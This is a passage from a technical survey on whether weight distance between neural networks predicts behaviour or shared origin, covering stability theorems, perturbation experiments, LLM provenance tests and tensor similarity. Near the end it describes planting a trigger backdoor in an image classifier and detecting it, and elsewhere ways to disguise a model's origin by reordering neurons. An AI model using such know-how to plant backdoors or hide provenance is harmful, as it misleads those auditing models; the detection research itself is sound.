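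Dhawan and colleagues found the quadratic approximation inadequate even for related networks. They studied continual learning, in which one network must learn a series of tasks without forgetting earlier ones. A common method, elastic weight consolidation, uses the diagonal of the Fisher matrix to discourage changes to important weights. In several of their examples, even the exact quadratic form gave poor results. The full matrix is also impractical, since for ResNet-50 it would have about 650 trillion entries.

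Their alternative keeps the products between layers and simplifies only the activations. It assumes that the second network's ReLUs are active for the same inputs as the first's, then replaces the exact pattern of active neurons with the share of inputs that activate each neuron. This worked better than earlier methods that did not store training examples. But the assumption fails when neurons do not correspond. Using network A's exact pattern for its twin gives a function distance of 3.54 on the four test inputs, although the true distance is 0.

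### Close functions with distant weights

Conversely, two networks with similar functions need not have similar weights, because symmetries allow different weights to compute the same function. A fairer comparison allows us to replace one network's weights with any others that compute the same function. If such a replacement can always bring the weights of networks with similar functions close together, the parametrisation is inverse stable.

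Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2020), in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*, first circulated in 2018, proved that for any continuous activation, the largest difference between two networks' outputs on a bounded region approaches zero as one network's weights approach the other's. They also proved that networks computing similar functions need not have similar weights.

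Berner and colleagues give a precise definition. Choose a set of allowed weights and a way of measuring the distance between functions. The set is inverse stable if there are positive constants s and p such that, for any allowed weights Γ and any function g that some allowed weights compute, there are allowed weights Φ that compute g and satisfy

largest difference between Φ and Γ in any single weight ≤ s × (distance between g and the function of Γ)ᵖ

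A perfect alignment method would find the Φ closest to Γ. Where inverse stability fails, even that Φ can be far from Γ, however closely the functions agree. The Euclidean distance is at least as large as the largest difference in any single weight, so the failures below apply to it too.

One counterexample uses a function with tiny outputs and an exploding gradient:

g(x) = k ReLU(kx1) − k ReLU(kx1 − x2/k²)

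Let k = 10 and let both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The sums inside the two ReLUs then differ by at most 0.01, and multiplying by 10 gives an output of at most 0.1 in absolute value. But when x2 = 1, the output rises from 0 to 0.1 as x1 goes from 0 to 0.001, which is a slope of 100.

A network with two hidden ReLU neurons, no biases and no weight larger than M can have a slope of at most 2M² with respect to x1. The slope of g reaches 100, so every such network that computes g must contain a weight of at least √(100/2), or about 7.1. In general, g has outputs of at most 1/k and a slope that reaches k², so some weight must be at least k/√2. As k grows, g approaches the function that is always zero. A network whose weights are all zero computes that function, but the distance between those weights and any weights that compute g keeps growing. Petersen and colleagues prove that the same happens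 at any depth, and for essentially every activation in common use, if the first hidden layer has at least three neurons.

Comparing slopes as well as outputs would reveal this difference. Berner and colleagues therefore measure the distance between two functions by the largest difference in any of their partial derivatives. By this measure, g with k = 10 is 100 away from the zero function. But networks whose slopes agree closely can still have weights that are far apart, as their next example shows.

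### Inactive and duplicate neurons

Take a network with one hidden ReLU neuron, whose incoming weights are (r, 0) and whose output weight is 0. The neuron is inactive, and the network always outputs zero. Compare it with the function

g(x) = (1/k) ReLU(x2)

The slopes of the two functions differ by at most 1/k, and so do their outputs when x2 is between −1 and 1. Any one-neuron network that computes g must have incoming weights (0, a) and an output weight c, where a and c are positive and ac = 1/k. Its first incoming weight is 0, while the inactive neuron's is r, so the Euclidean distance between the two networks' weights is at least r. If r = 100 and k = 1,000, the weights are at least 100 apart, but the outputs differ by at most 0.001 over that range of x2.

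If a neuron's output weight is zero, its incoming weights can have any values without affecting the function, but they still count fully in the distance. A large distance can also accompany a small change in function when the output weight is only close to zero. For example, a neuron with incoming weights (100, 0) and an output weight of 0.0001 computes 0.01 ReLU(x1). Replacing this with 0.01 ReLU(x2) changes the slope in each input by at most 0.01, but any weights that compute the new function are at least 100 away from the original ones.

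Rescaling can fix both cases. If we rescale each neuron so that its largest incoming and outgoing weights are equal in size, the inactive neuron's weights all become zero. The neuron that computes g then has incoming and outgoing weights of 1/√k, or 0.032 for k = 1,000, and the weight distance between the two networks is small again.

Duplicate neurons cause a failure that rescaling cannot repair. Let both hidden neurons of a network have incoming weights (1, 0) and an output weight of 1, so that the network computes 2 ReLU(x1). Adding (1/k) ReLU(x2) changes the function as little as before. But with only two hidden neurons, the network needs one for each input, so one of the duplicates must switch from x1 to x2, and its first incoming weight must change from 1 to 0 however large k is.

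Neurons with opposite weights can also cancel. The weight vectors (1, −½), (−1, −½) and (0, 1) add up to zero, so at every input their three ReLU outputs have the same sum as those of the three negated vectors. A six-neuron network that subtracts one sum from the other always outputs zero, although none of its neurons is inactive or a duplicate. Making this network compute a new feature can require a weight change of at least a fixed size, however small the feature's output is.

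These cases also affect training. Petersen and colleagues point out that a network may have a very small error while its weights are still far from the best ones. Berner and colleagues construct a network with an inactive neuron. No small change to this network's weights reduces its loss, even though functions arbitrarily close to its own have a lower loss. Reaching those functions would require turning the neuron's incoming weight vector by at least 45 degrees.

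Independently trained networks are unlikely to contain exact duplicate neurons or neurons with output weights of exactly zero. But large networks often have more neurons than their task needs, and Li and colleagues suggested that two runs can divide the same feature among different numbers of neurons, which could produce near-duplicates.

### When close functions have close weights

Berner and colleagues prove that ruling out these cases restores inverse stability for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no biases. They place three restrictions on the weights:

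- Each neuron's largest incoming and outgoing weights are equal in size.
- No two neurons have incoming weights that point in the same direction.
- The last two incoming weights of every neuron are positive, so that no two neurons can have opposite directions.

For any two networks in this set, one can then choose weights for the second so that

largest single weight difference ≤ 4 × √(largest slope difference)

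The square root appears because a neuron's contribution to the slope is the product of an incoming and an outgoing weight. If the product is 0.0001, balanced weights are 0.01 each.

The first two restrictions do not limit which functions the networks can compute. The third does, but adding two constant inputs, 1 and −1, and one more hidden neuron makes up for it. The weights on the constant inputs then replace a bias.

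The theorem gives only a weak guarantee in practice. If the slopes differ by at most 0.0001 everywhere, single weights can still differ by 0.04. Weights in the 512-by-512 layer from the earlier examples are typically about 0.06 in size, and limiting the difference to that size requires the slopes to agree within roughly 0.0002 everywhere. Comparing outputs on test data cannot establish such agreement, because it does not check the slopes between the test inputs.

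For deeper ReLU networks, Berner and colleagues leave the question open. Each neuron can discard part of what it receives from the previous layer, which creates further degenerate cases. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) gives a condition under which deep ReLU networks that compute exactly the same function have equivalent weights, excluding certain exceptional weights. However, exact equality is a much stronger assumption than the near-agreement of two training runs.

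The results are better for tanh networks, which have no rescaling symmetry. *Irreducible Shallow Tanh Neural Networks Are a Manifold* (Bioli, Gonnella et al., November 2026) proves a form of inverse stability for tanh networks with one hidden layer. In the paper, a network is irreducible if it has no redundant neurons, meaning that no hidden neuron has all-zero incoming weights or all-zero outgoing weights, and no two have incoming weights and biases that are equal or exact negatives of each other.

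Their theorem concerns a sequence of networks whose functions approach that of an irreducible network with the same number of hidden neurons. It requires only that the average difference in outputs over a bounded region of inputs approach zero, with no condition on slopes. Under these conditions, the weights in the sequence cannot grow without limit.

If the networks' functions converge to that of an irreducible network and their weights stay bounded, the weights also converge to that network's weights, apart from reordering and sign flips. A bounded sequence of weights has at least one limit point, and by continuity every limit point computes the irreducible network's function. No network with fewer neurons can compute that function, and the function determines the irreducible network's weights up to the order and signs of its neurons. Every limit point is therefore the irreducible network,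 possibly with neurons reordered or signs flipped.

The theorem does not bound how far apart the weights can be for a given difference in outputs. For example, replacing the irreducible one-neuron network 0.001 tanh(100x1) with 0.001 tanh(100x2) changes the output by less than 0.002 everywhere but moves the weights by about 141. Reordering neurons or flipping signs cannot shorten that distance. Similar outputs guarantee similar weights only when the outputs differ by less than the contribution of the neuron that contributes least.

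For tanh networks of any depth, Grohs and Trödler (2026), in *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks*, show that redundant neurons are the only source of small weight changes that leave the function unchanged to first order. They identify three cases:

- If a neuron's incoming weights are all zero, its output is constant, and the biases of the next layer can absorb any change in its outgoing weights.
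- If its outgoing weights are all zero, its bias can take any value.
- If two neurons in a layer have the same output up to sign, changes in their outgoing weights can cancel.

For almost every choice of weights in a tanh network, any sufficiently small weight change alters the function roughly in proportion to its size. This is never true of ReLU networks, because every hidden neuron can be rescaled without changing the function.

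Grohs and Trödler also prove that if such a network has P parameters, its exact outputs at almost any 2P + 1 inputs determine its weights up to reordering and sign flips. For example, a tanh network with two inputs, two hidden neurons, one output and biases has nine parameters, so 19 inputs are enough. Two independently trained networks, however, agree only approximately. For deep networks, the result about small changes applies only to networks whose weights are already close, so it doesn't limit how far apart the weights from two separate training runs can be.

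## Whether weight distance predicted behaviour or shared origin in experiments

No theorem gives a useful bound on how much two independently trained networks differ in function, so researchers have had to measure how weight distance relates to behaviour. The results depend heavily on whether the networks started from the same weights. Weights have proved much better evidence of a shared origin than of similar behaviour.

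### Weight and function distance within one training run

In 2018, Benjamin and colleagues tracked three CIFAR-10 networks trained from separate initialisations. The networks' weights moved apart, but the functions they computed followed nearly the same path early in training. Their outputs were already similar before training, probably because an untrained classifier gives every class a similar probability whatever its random weights.

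Benjamin and colleagues compared weight distance with function distance, the difference in outputs, within a single training run of a network with four convolutional layers. Function distance from the initial network rose steadily with weight distance, but the slope changed during training. Between successive passes through the data, the correlation was negative for most of training, so passes that moved the weights more tended to change the outputs less. Between single training steps, the two distances were correlated late in training but less so at the start, when the network was learning fastest.

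The ratio of function distance to weight distance fell during training and levelled off at about the 60th pass through the training data, when the test error stopped improving. The network's weights and function both kept changing after that. A given change in weights therefore had a larger effect on the outputs early in training than later. Batch normalisation and weight decay altered some of these trends, but the ratio also changed without them, and a network trained on MNIST behaved similarly. One cannot convert weight distance into function distance without knowing the stage of training, even when comparing a network with its own earlier states.

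### Copies that separate after a tiny change

Kwok and colleagues studied how small a difference can separate two training runs. They trained a network to a chosen step, copied it, and added a small disturbance to the weights of one copy. Both copies then trained to the end on the same examples in the same order, with the same random image alterations and deterministic arithmetic. Without a disturbance, the two copies ended up identical, so any difference had to come from the disturbance.

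Kwok and colleagues disturbed a network's weights either along the gradient on a separate batch of examples, like one extra training step, or in a random direction. They expressed the size of each disturbance as a percentage of the norm of the weights at initialisation.

For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a disturbance of 0.01% before the first training step led to a large loss barrier between the trained copies. Even changing a single weight, by less than the noise that hardware normally introduces, produced a barrier. The same disturbances had much less effect when applied 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only disturbances of about 10% produced any barrier. A wider, shallower network and a slower increase in the learning rate made training more stable, but even together they did not remove the barriers caused by disturbances at the start.

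Kwok and colleagues then compared the final weight distance between the copies with the loss barrier. The relation varied from one kind of network to another:

| Network | Training after the copy | Relation between weight distance and barrier |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, from random weights | CIFAR-10 | Strong |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on one CIFAR dataset | The other CIFAR dataset | Similar to ResNet-20 |
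| ViT-base, a pretrained image transformer | CIFAR-100 | Weak or absent |
| BERT, a pretrained language model | Five language tasks | Little or none |
| OLMo-1B, a pretrained language model | Mathematics problems | Clearer than for BERT |

For ResNet-20, the relation was log-linear, so the points lay close to a straight line on a plot with one logarithmic axis. Kwok and colleagues suggest that the relation may appear only in smaller models. The OLMo result counts against this, because OLMo-1B, with about a billion parameters, is much larger than ViT-base, which has 86 million.

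Even where the relation holds, the distances have no common scale. Two copies of ResNet-50, fully pretrained on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, ended up 39.4 apart when the disturbance at the start of fine-tuning was 0.001% and 40.4 apart when it was 1%. The barrier was 0.00 in both cases. When the datasets were swapped, some copies ended up more than 70 apart with a barrier of only 0.01.

### Why matching did not lower the barriers

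If the disturbance had only reordered similar neurons in the copies, matching should have removed the barriers. Kwok and colleagues applied weight matching to the ResNet-20 copies, and the barriers stayed as high as before. They suggest that either the copies had learned different functions or a better pairing existed and the algorithm failed to find it.

They favour the first reading, because weight matching usually lowers the barrier at least somewhat between networks with different initial weights, but here it had no effect. Their measurements of behaviour also support it. The higher the barrier, the more the copies' final hidden activations differed. Combining two classifiers helps only if they make different mistakes, and in the ResNet-20 experiments, combining the outputs of two copies gave better test accuracy when those activations were less alike.

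The second reading is still possible. Sharma and colleagues found that weight matching failed on VGG-16 networks trained for fewer than about 80 passes through the data, and the standard ResNet-20 runs here lasted about 64 passes. These networks were also much narrower than the ResNet-20 versions that Ito and colleagues merged successfully. A failure of weight matching is therefore limited evidence on its own. For BERT and ViT, weight matching left every neuron in place. Fine-tuning may preserve the order of the neurons, or the algorithm may have missed other pairings.

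### Fifty transformers trained on one mathematical task

*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (Konda, 2026) compared 50 small transformers that differed in their random seeds. Each network learned to classify elliptic curves, which are given by equations such as y² = x³ + ax + b, as rank 0 or rank 1. A curve has finitely many solutions in fractions if its rank is 0 and infinitely many if its rank is 1. The networks received 128 numbers for each curve, derived from counts of its solutions in modular arithmetic.

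The networks were about 99% accurate. Pairs of networks agreed on 99.2% of the test curves on average, and every pair agreed on more than 98.8%. But mixing two networks' weights usually made accuracy much worse. Konda evaluated 21 points on the line between the weights of each of the 1,225 pairs and defined the barrier as 1 minus the lowest accuracy. The barrier ranged from 0.18 to 0.89, with an average of 0.556. The lowest accuracy was therefore about 44% on average, which is worse than guessing between two answers, and it was 11% for the worst pair.

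The networks agree often partly because they are accurate. If each network is wrong on 0.9% of the curves, two networks can disagree on at most 1.8%. They disagreed on only 0.8%, so both gave the same wrong answer on about 0.5%. This means that a typical network shared more than half of its errors with any other network. Konda concludes that all 50 effectively compute the same function. The shared errors are consistent with this, but they may also occur because some curves are hard to classify from 128 numbers, whatever rule a network has learned. Agreement on the chosen class also does not show that the networks gave the same probabilities, or that they would agree on other kinds of curves.

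Konda found that networks can make almost identical predictions even when averaging their weights fails. Konda did not match or rescale the neurons, so the reported barriers include the effects of neuron order and scale. The study did not report the Euclidean distances between the networks' weights.

### Starting weights, architecture and the choice of outcome

The shared starting point explains much of the difference between these results. Two copies of one network begin close together with their neurons in the same order, so their final distance reflects how far training has separated them. That distance varies from pair to pair, so it can correlate with other quantities. Independent networks with similar norms all stay near the chance distance, so their distances hardly vary and can predict little about how much their functions differ.

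Architecture matters too, since the ResNets showed a strong relation and BERT did not. But OLMo and BERT are both language transformers, so neither the type of network nor the type of data fully explains the difference. The amount of pretraining, the task and the fine-tuning settings also varied between the experiments.

The choice of outcome may matter most. Kwok and colleagues related weight distance to the loss barrier. Because the loss changes continuously with the weights, networks that are close enough together cannot have a high barrier between them. A small function distance does not limit the barrier in this way. Network A and its swapped twin have a function distance of 0 but a barrier of 1.25. Among Konda's networks, the barrier varied nearly fivefold, while the share of curves on which two networks disagreed ranged only from about 0.5% to 1.2%. A strong relation between weight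 distance and barrier is therefore not evidence that weight distance predicts behaviour.

### Testing for a shared origin

Weight distance is more useful for testing whether two models began from independent random weights, the question Zhu and colleagues address. Their test relies on the arbitrary order of the neurons. The usual initialisation draws every neuron in a hidden layer from the same distribution, so every order is equally likely. Common training algorithms such as SGD and Adam treat every position alike, so reordering the neurons before training gives the same result as reordering them afterwards.

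It follows that each reordered copy of a trained model A could just as easily have been the model that training produced. If model B is independent of A, it should not be systematically closer to A than to the reordered copies. The test has three steps:

1. Measure the similarity between A and B, for example by the weight distance with its sign reversed.
2. Reorder A's neurons at random, adjust the neighbouring layers so that its function stays the same, and measure the similarity to B again. Repeat this 99 times.
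3. Count the copies that are at least as similar to B as A itself is, add 1, and divide by 100.

If A is more similar to B than all 99 copies are, the test gives a p-value of 0.01, a result that would occur by chance only once in 100 tests of independent models. The method breaks ties between scores at random. The guarantee on chance results holds however B was trained, so the developer of A can apply the test without trusting whoever released B.

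With 99 copies, the p-value can't fall below 0.01. A faster version avoids this limit by matching the neurons of A and B on cosine similarity, then checking whether matched neurons tend to have the same positions in both models. For independent models, the matching is a random permutation, whose statistical behaviour is known. Zhu and colleagues apply this test to the feed-forward part of every layer and combine the p-values.

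They tested 21 published models with the Llama-7B architecture, which form 210 pairs. Of these, 69 pairs were related and 141 were independent. The faster test gave a p-value below about 10⁻³⁰⁷, the limit of ordinary computer arithmetic, for all 69 related pairs. The p-values for independent pairs were spread between 0 and 1, as they should be. Some of the comparisons with Llama 2 show the contrast between weights and outputs:

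| Model compared with Llama 2 | Related? | Output divergence (logarithm) | p-value from weight distance | p-value from matched weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | No | −11.10 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Amber | No | −10.69 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| OpenLLaMA | No | −8.38 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Code Llama | Yes | −10.62 | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma | Yes | −10.24 | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

The output divergence compares the models' probabilities for the next token, and a lower number means more similar outputs. By this measure, the independent models Llama 1 and Amber are closer to Llama 2 than its descendants Code Llama and Llemma are. Llemma had trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used for Llama 2, but its origin was still clear from its weights.

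Xu and colleagues had earlier found raw weight distance unreliable for detecting shared origin, because related models were sometimes further apart than independent ones. Zhu and colleagues suggest that their test succeeds because it in effect standardises the distance. For example, two related networks with norms of 100 and a cosine of 0.9 are 44.7 apart, while two unrelated networks with norms of 30 are only 42.4 apart, so judging by raw distance would wrongly make the unrelated pair look more closely related. But a randomly reordered copy of one related network would be about 141 from the other, because reordering leaves the norm unchanged and destroys most of the similarity.

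### Why a small similarity can be strong evidence

A similarity can be far above chance and still hardly shorten the distance, as with the layer cosines of image networks. The feed-forward matrix that Zhu and colleagues matched has about 45 million weights in each layer of a Llama-7B model. For a matrix of that size, a cosine of 0.01 is about 67 times the typical chance value but shortens the distance by only 0.5%. A small shared mean would not by itself give the test a low p-value, because reordering preserves the mean and the reordered copies would show the same similarity.

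Similar training alone does not explain a match between two models' weights either. Even if two runs learned exactly the same neurons, there would be no reason to expect them in the same order. Zhu and colleagues tested this by training two 7-billion-parameter OLMo models on the same dataset, with different initial weights and data orders. They applied four tests at four stages of training, up to 18 billion tokens. Only one of the 16 p-values was below 0.05, about as expected by chance. Yet the two models' outputs were at least as close, by the same divergence measure, as those of Llama 2 and its descendants in the table.

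A network can compute the same function with its neurons in many different orders, so two models normally share an order only through inheritance. This makes a shared order useful evidence of origin, but the many possible orders also interfere with comparisons of function. A shared order does not show that two models behave alike, because fine-tuning can change behaviour substantially while leaving the neurons in place. Zhu and colleagues' tests do not distinguish a parent and its child from two children of the same parent.

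### Disguised and partly copied models

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can reorder its neurons after fine-tuning. This leaves the outputs unchanged and defeats the test described above. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a second test for gated feed-forward layers, in which each hidden neuron has one row in W_gate and one in W_up. They run both models on the same text and match the neurons twice, first by their W_gate outputs and then by their W_up outputs.

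Reordering the neurons must move both of a neuron's rows together, or the network's function changes. The two matchings therefore agree for related models even after reordering, while for independent models one matching should not predict the other. The second test has no exact guarantee, but its results on the 141 independent pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values would be. Its results were practically zero for every related pair.

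As a harder challenge, the researchers took Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and replaced its feed-forward layers one at a time. Each replacement was twice as wide as the original layer and was trained from random weights to imitate its outputs. The test still linked every replacement to the corresponding layer of Llama 2. The weakest result was about 10⁻²⁶, for a layer that had imitated the original poorly. The replacements inherited no weights, so training a layer to copy another closely can apparently recreate its individual neurons. A positive result in this test can therefore come from either close imitation or inherited weights.

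The second test can also compare individual layers of models of different sizes. Meta had reported that it made Llama 3.2-3B by pruning Llama 3.1-8B. Zhu and colleagues identified which of the larger model's 32 layers had probably supplied each of the smaller model's 28. In the first layer, the 8,192 neurons that survived pruning were spread across the original 14,336, rather than being the first 8,192.

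They also used the faster version of the first test to compare Mistral-7B with StripedHyena, a model built partly from Mistral-7B's layers. In the first layer, the query matrices gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁹⁰, but W_gate and W_up gave 0.52 and 0.72. Comparing models layer by layer can therefore show which parts of one came from another, even though layer-by-layer distance is a poor guide to where two functions differ.

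### Fingerprints and family trees

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, do not list a parent, the model they were developed from. The paper's tool samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a model's weights, instead of downloading about 15 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model, and compares the sample with a database of known models. It gives a probability with its verdict and can return no verdict. It can also analyse merged models, because it always samples the same positions. If a developer mixes 60% of one model with 40% of another, the sampled weights are the same mixture of the parents' sampled weights.

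Other fingerprints use summary statistics rather than individual weights. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) computes the standard deviation of each attention matrix in every layer and compares how these values vary with depth. Reordering the neurons does not change this profile, but two models can have similar profiles without sharing any weights.

Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, examined this problem with more than 110 pairs of published models. Some pairs were independent, some came from the same series but had different sizes, and some shared a pretrained parent. Their fingerprint was the Frobenius norm of each type of weight matrix, listed layer by layer. If the models had different numbers of layers, they stretched the lists to equal length before calculating the Pearson correlation. The scores were highest for models with a shared parent, lower for models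 from the same series and lowest for independent models. Three earlier weight fingerprints also gave high scores to models with a shared parent. One of them could not compare models of different depths, and the other two did not clearly separate same-series pairs from independent ones.

Models of different sizes from one series can have similar norms because their developer used the same architecture and training recipe. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of copied weights than a match between individual neurons. Rotations and reorderings preserve a matrix's norm, but the profile is still easy to disguise because rescaling neurons changes the norm without changing what the network computes.

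In a public dispute in South Korea, the head of Sionic AI suggested that Upstage's Solar Open 100B might be a fine-tuned version of a Chinese model, GLM-4.5-Air, because their LayerNorm gains had a cosine similarity of 96.8%, KoreaTechDesk reported. Zero is the wrong baseline for this comparison, because the gains start at 1 and mostly stay positive. Two unrelated lists of gains with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 have a cosine of about 0.25/(0.25 + 0.01), or 0.96.

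Sionic AI later revised its conclusion in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, which found an average cosine of 0.95 between the gains of corresponding layers in Solar and GLM, and 0.94 between those of layers at different depths. Microsoft's unrelated Phi model had a cosine of about 0.99 with both. Once the means were subtracted, the correlation between Solar and GLM was about 0.01, compared with almost 1 between GLM and INTELLECT-3, which is known to derive from it. Sionic AI concluded that the gains alone are not enough to determine origin. Randomly reordering one model's gains would have exposed the problem, because the cosine would have stayed almost as high.

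Some traces of origin also appear in a model's outputs, although the overall output divergence did not reveal them. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that random initial weights make a language model favour certain tokens before training, and that these preferences remain detectable throughout training. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, found that text can reveal which of several models produced it, even when the models trained on identical data and differed only in random seed. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares models' outputs on 250 inputs, so it can be used when the models share no weights. Its similarity scores suggest possible relationships, which more specific tests can then check.

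## Similarity measures that ignore reparametrisation

One can compare quantities that reparametrisation does not change instead of correcting the weights for symmetries. Function distance on test data is one such quantity, but it gives no information about other inputs. The measures in this section ignore different weight changes, and several also ignore changes that affect the function.

### Tensor similarity for one bilinear layer

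Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues want a measure that needs no data, ignores every symmetry and is quick to compute. They doubt that ordinary networks allow all three, so they use networks that multiply numbers instead of applying ReLU. In a bilinear layer, each hidden neuron computes two weighted sums of the input and multiplies them. If neuron h has weights lₕ and rₕ for the two sums and output weight dₕ, the layer computes

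f(x) = Σₕ dₕ (lₕ · x)(rₕ · x)

This is a gated feed-forward layer without its activation. (A constant input of 1 can supply biases, which the examples below leave out.) Multiplying out the brackets gives

f(x) = Σⱼ Σₖ Aⱼₖ xⱼxₖ, where Aⱼₖ = Σₕ dₕ lₕⱼ rₕₖ

Reordering the neurons or moving a factor between l, r and d does not change the matrix A. A layer with several outputs has one such matrix per output, and together they form a three-dimensional array, or tensor.

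Different matrices can still give the same function. A neuron with l = (1, 0) and r = (0, 1) computes x1x2, and its matrix has a single 1 in row 1, column 2. Swapping l and r moves the 1 to row 2, column 1. The neuron still computes x1x2, but the cosine similarity between the two matrices is 0.

The remedy is to split A into a symmetric part, ½(A + Aᵀ), and an antisymmetric part, ½(A − Aᵀ). In the antisymmetric part, the entry for (j, k) is the negative of the entry for (k, j), and xⱼxₖ equals xₖxⱼ, so the two terms cancel for every input. In the example, the antisymmetric part contributes ½x₁x₂ − ½x₂x₁ = 0. Only the symmetric part affects the output, and two different symmetric matrices always give different functions.

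The next step is to relate the matrices to the outputs. Let g be a second network with matrix B, and let S and T be the symmetric parts of A and B. If the inputs are independent standard normal numbers, the expected product of the two outputs is

E[f(x)g(x)] = 2 Σⱼ Σₖ SⱼₖTⱼₖ + (Σⱼ Aⱼⱼ)(Σⱼ Bⱼⱼ)

This holds because the average of a product of four inputs is zero unless the inputs form pairs. Tensor similarity is the corresponding cosine:

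sim(f, g) = E[fg] / √(E[f²] E[g²])

The formula uses only the weights, but it compares the outputs over the whole normal distribution. It equals 1 exactly when one function is a positive multiple of the other. The same quantities give the squared function distance on these inputs, E[f²] + E[g²] − 2E[fg].

The table compares the neuron that computes x1x2 with four other networks:

| Second network | Cosine of A and B | Tensor similarity |
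|---|---|---|
| x2 · x1 (l and r swapped) | 0 | 1 |
| ¼(x1 + x2)² − ¼(x1 − x2)² | 0.71 | 1 |
| x1 · (x1 + x2) | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| x1 · x1 | 0 | 0 |

The network in the second row computes x1x2 with two neurons. It counts as the same function under tensor similarity, so this measure also handles split and duplicate neurons, which matching and rescaling cannot. The plain cosine gives that network the same score as x1 · (x1 + x2), a different function.

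Cancelling parts can also make networks look more similar than they are. Suppose one network computes x1² and another x2², and both contain neurons computing 10x1x2 and −10x2x1. These two neurons cancel, but they raise the plain cosine to 200/201 (0.995). The tensor similarity is 1/3, which is above zero because neither function is ever negative.

### Deeper networks

Each further bilinear layer doubles the degree of the polynomial that the network computes, so the full tensor soon becomes too large to write out. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues avoid this by working upward one layer at a time. They keep a matrix G of inner products between every unit of one network and every unit of the other. At the input, G is the identity. For a hidden neuron with weights l and r in one network and a neuron with l′ and r′ in the other, the inner product is

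(lᵀGl′)(rᵀGr′) + (lᵀGr′)(rᵀGl′)

Applying both networks' output weights to these values gives G for the next layer, and the trace of the last G is the inner product of the two whole networks. The second term accounts for swaps of l and r. The neurons don't need to be matched, because G relates every neuron in one network to every neuron in the other.

This procedure symmetrises each layer separately, since symmetrising the whole tensor would require writing it out. In an online summary, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues call it a very tight approximation, but it can fail in principle. For example, one two-layer network might compute (x1x2)(x3x4) and another might compute the same function as (x1x3)(x2x4). Every inner product between their first-layer neurons is 0, so the procedure gives a similarity of 0. In deep networks, a score of 1 still guarantees that the functions are proportional, but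 a low score does not mean that they differ. This example is hand-built, and trained networks may rarely behave this way.

### Forgetting, backdoors and modular addition

The main experiments used SVHN, a collection of house-number digits from street photographs, and a network with one bilinear layer of 256 hidden neurons. In the first experiment, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained the network on the digits 0 to 4 and then added one digit at a time up to 9. In three further stages, they continued training on all ten digits, then removed 9, then added it again.

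Tensor similarity clearly separated the training stages that included the digit 9 from those that did not. The plain cosine of the weights and a comparison of outputs separated them much less clearly. The change was clearest in the part of the tensor that produces the output for 9. After the network had forgotten 9, this part resembled its state before the network first learned 9 and was almost orthogonal to its state in the stages that included 9. Continuing to train on all ten digits had no such effect.

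These checkpoints all came from one run, so the neurons kept their positions and the plain cosine was a reasonable measure. In another test, the researchers independently trained a second network with a different seed and a different subset of the images, and recorded how its tensor changed when it learned 9. The first network's similarity to this change fell when they removed 9 from its training and recovered when they restored it. Tensor similarity therefore detected the same learned ability in two independently trained networks without matching their neurons.

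In the second experiment, they planted a backdoor, a hidden rule that a particular pattern triggers. They stamped a small black diamond on 10% of the training images and labelled those images 9. The trigger then worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean test images remained at 81%. To measure how well each method separated checkpoints from before and after the change, they subtracted the average similarity between the two groups from the average similarity within them:

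| Comparison | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Plain cosine of the weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on stamped images | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on images stamped with the trigger worked best, but it requires knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity can be computed without that knowledge, but its separation of 0.24 shows only that the function changed. Attributing the change to a backdoor would require knowing how much ordinary further training changes the score.

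The third experiment trained one bilinear layer to add numbers modulo 113. The network soon fitted its training examples, but its accuracy on new ones jumped from chance to perfect only later, a pattern called grokking. Tensor similarity divided the training run into three phases: the initial network, memorisation and the final solution. It kept changing after accuracy had reached its maximum, revealing a late reorganisation that comparing predicted answers alone would have missed. The network was still adjusting the wave frequencies it used for addition, and these settled only near the end of training.

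The researchers also applied tensor similarity to 101 checkpoints of a two-layer language model. It showed several distinct phases, while other measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest. The researchers did not investigate what the differences between phases corresponded to, so it is unclear how much these differences matter for the model's behaviour.

### Special architectures and Gaussian inputs

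The main limitation of tensor similarity is that it does not apply to most current networks. ReLU and softmax are not polynomials, so a network that uses them cannot be combined into one finite tensor. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues cite evidence that multiplicative transformers perform about as well as standard ones, but computing the measure for an existing ReLU network still requires first replacing it with a different kind of network.

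The choice of Gaussian inputs matters too. The researchers trained small bilinear networks to find the second-largest of four numbers, using nine input distributions. Tensor similarity and the cosine between the networks' outputs on those distributions had a correlation above 0.9 for eight distributions and 0.61 for the ninth, in which the last number was always −10. That number was almost never the second-largest, so many weights had little effect on the result but still counted in the tensor.

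A reader of the online summary raised a related objection that, in a language model, differences on random strings of text could account for a disproportionate share of the score, although users hardly ever enter such strings. The reply was that showing these differences is an advantage, and that the measure can be adapted to a dataset, for example by using the dataset's covariance matrix.

Including unusual inputs is useful when searching for a hidden backdoor, but not when testing whether two models behave alike in normal use. Adapting the measure to a dataset makes it dependent on data. Using the dataset's covariance matrix is also only a partial solution, because the expected product of two bilinear outputs depends on averages of products of four input coordinates, while a covariance matrix only describes coordinates in pairs.

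### Where ReLU neurons are active

For ReLU layers, Kutomanov proposes comparing neurons by the inputs that activate them. A ReLU neuron is active on one side of the boundary where its weighted sum is zero. Rescaling the neuron does not move this boundary. In practice, one takes a sample of inputs and records which of them activate each neuron. The distance between two neurons is the Jaccard distance:

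1 − (inputs that activate both) / (inputs that activate at least one)

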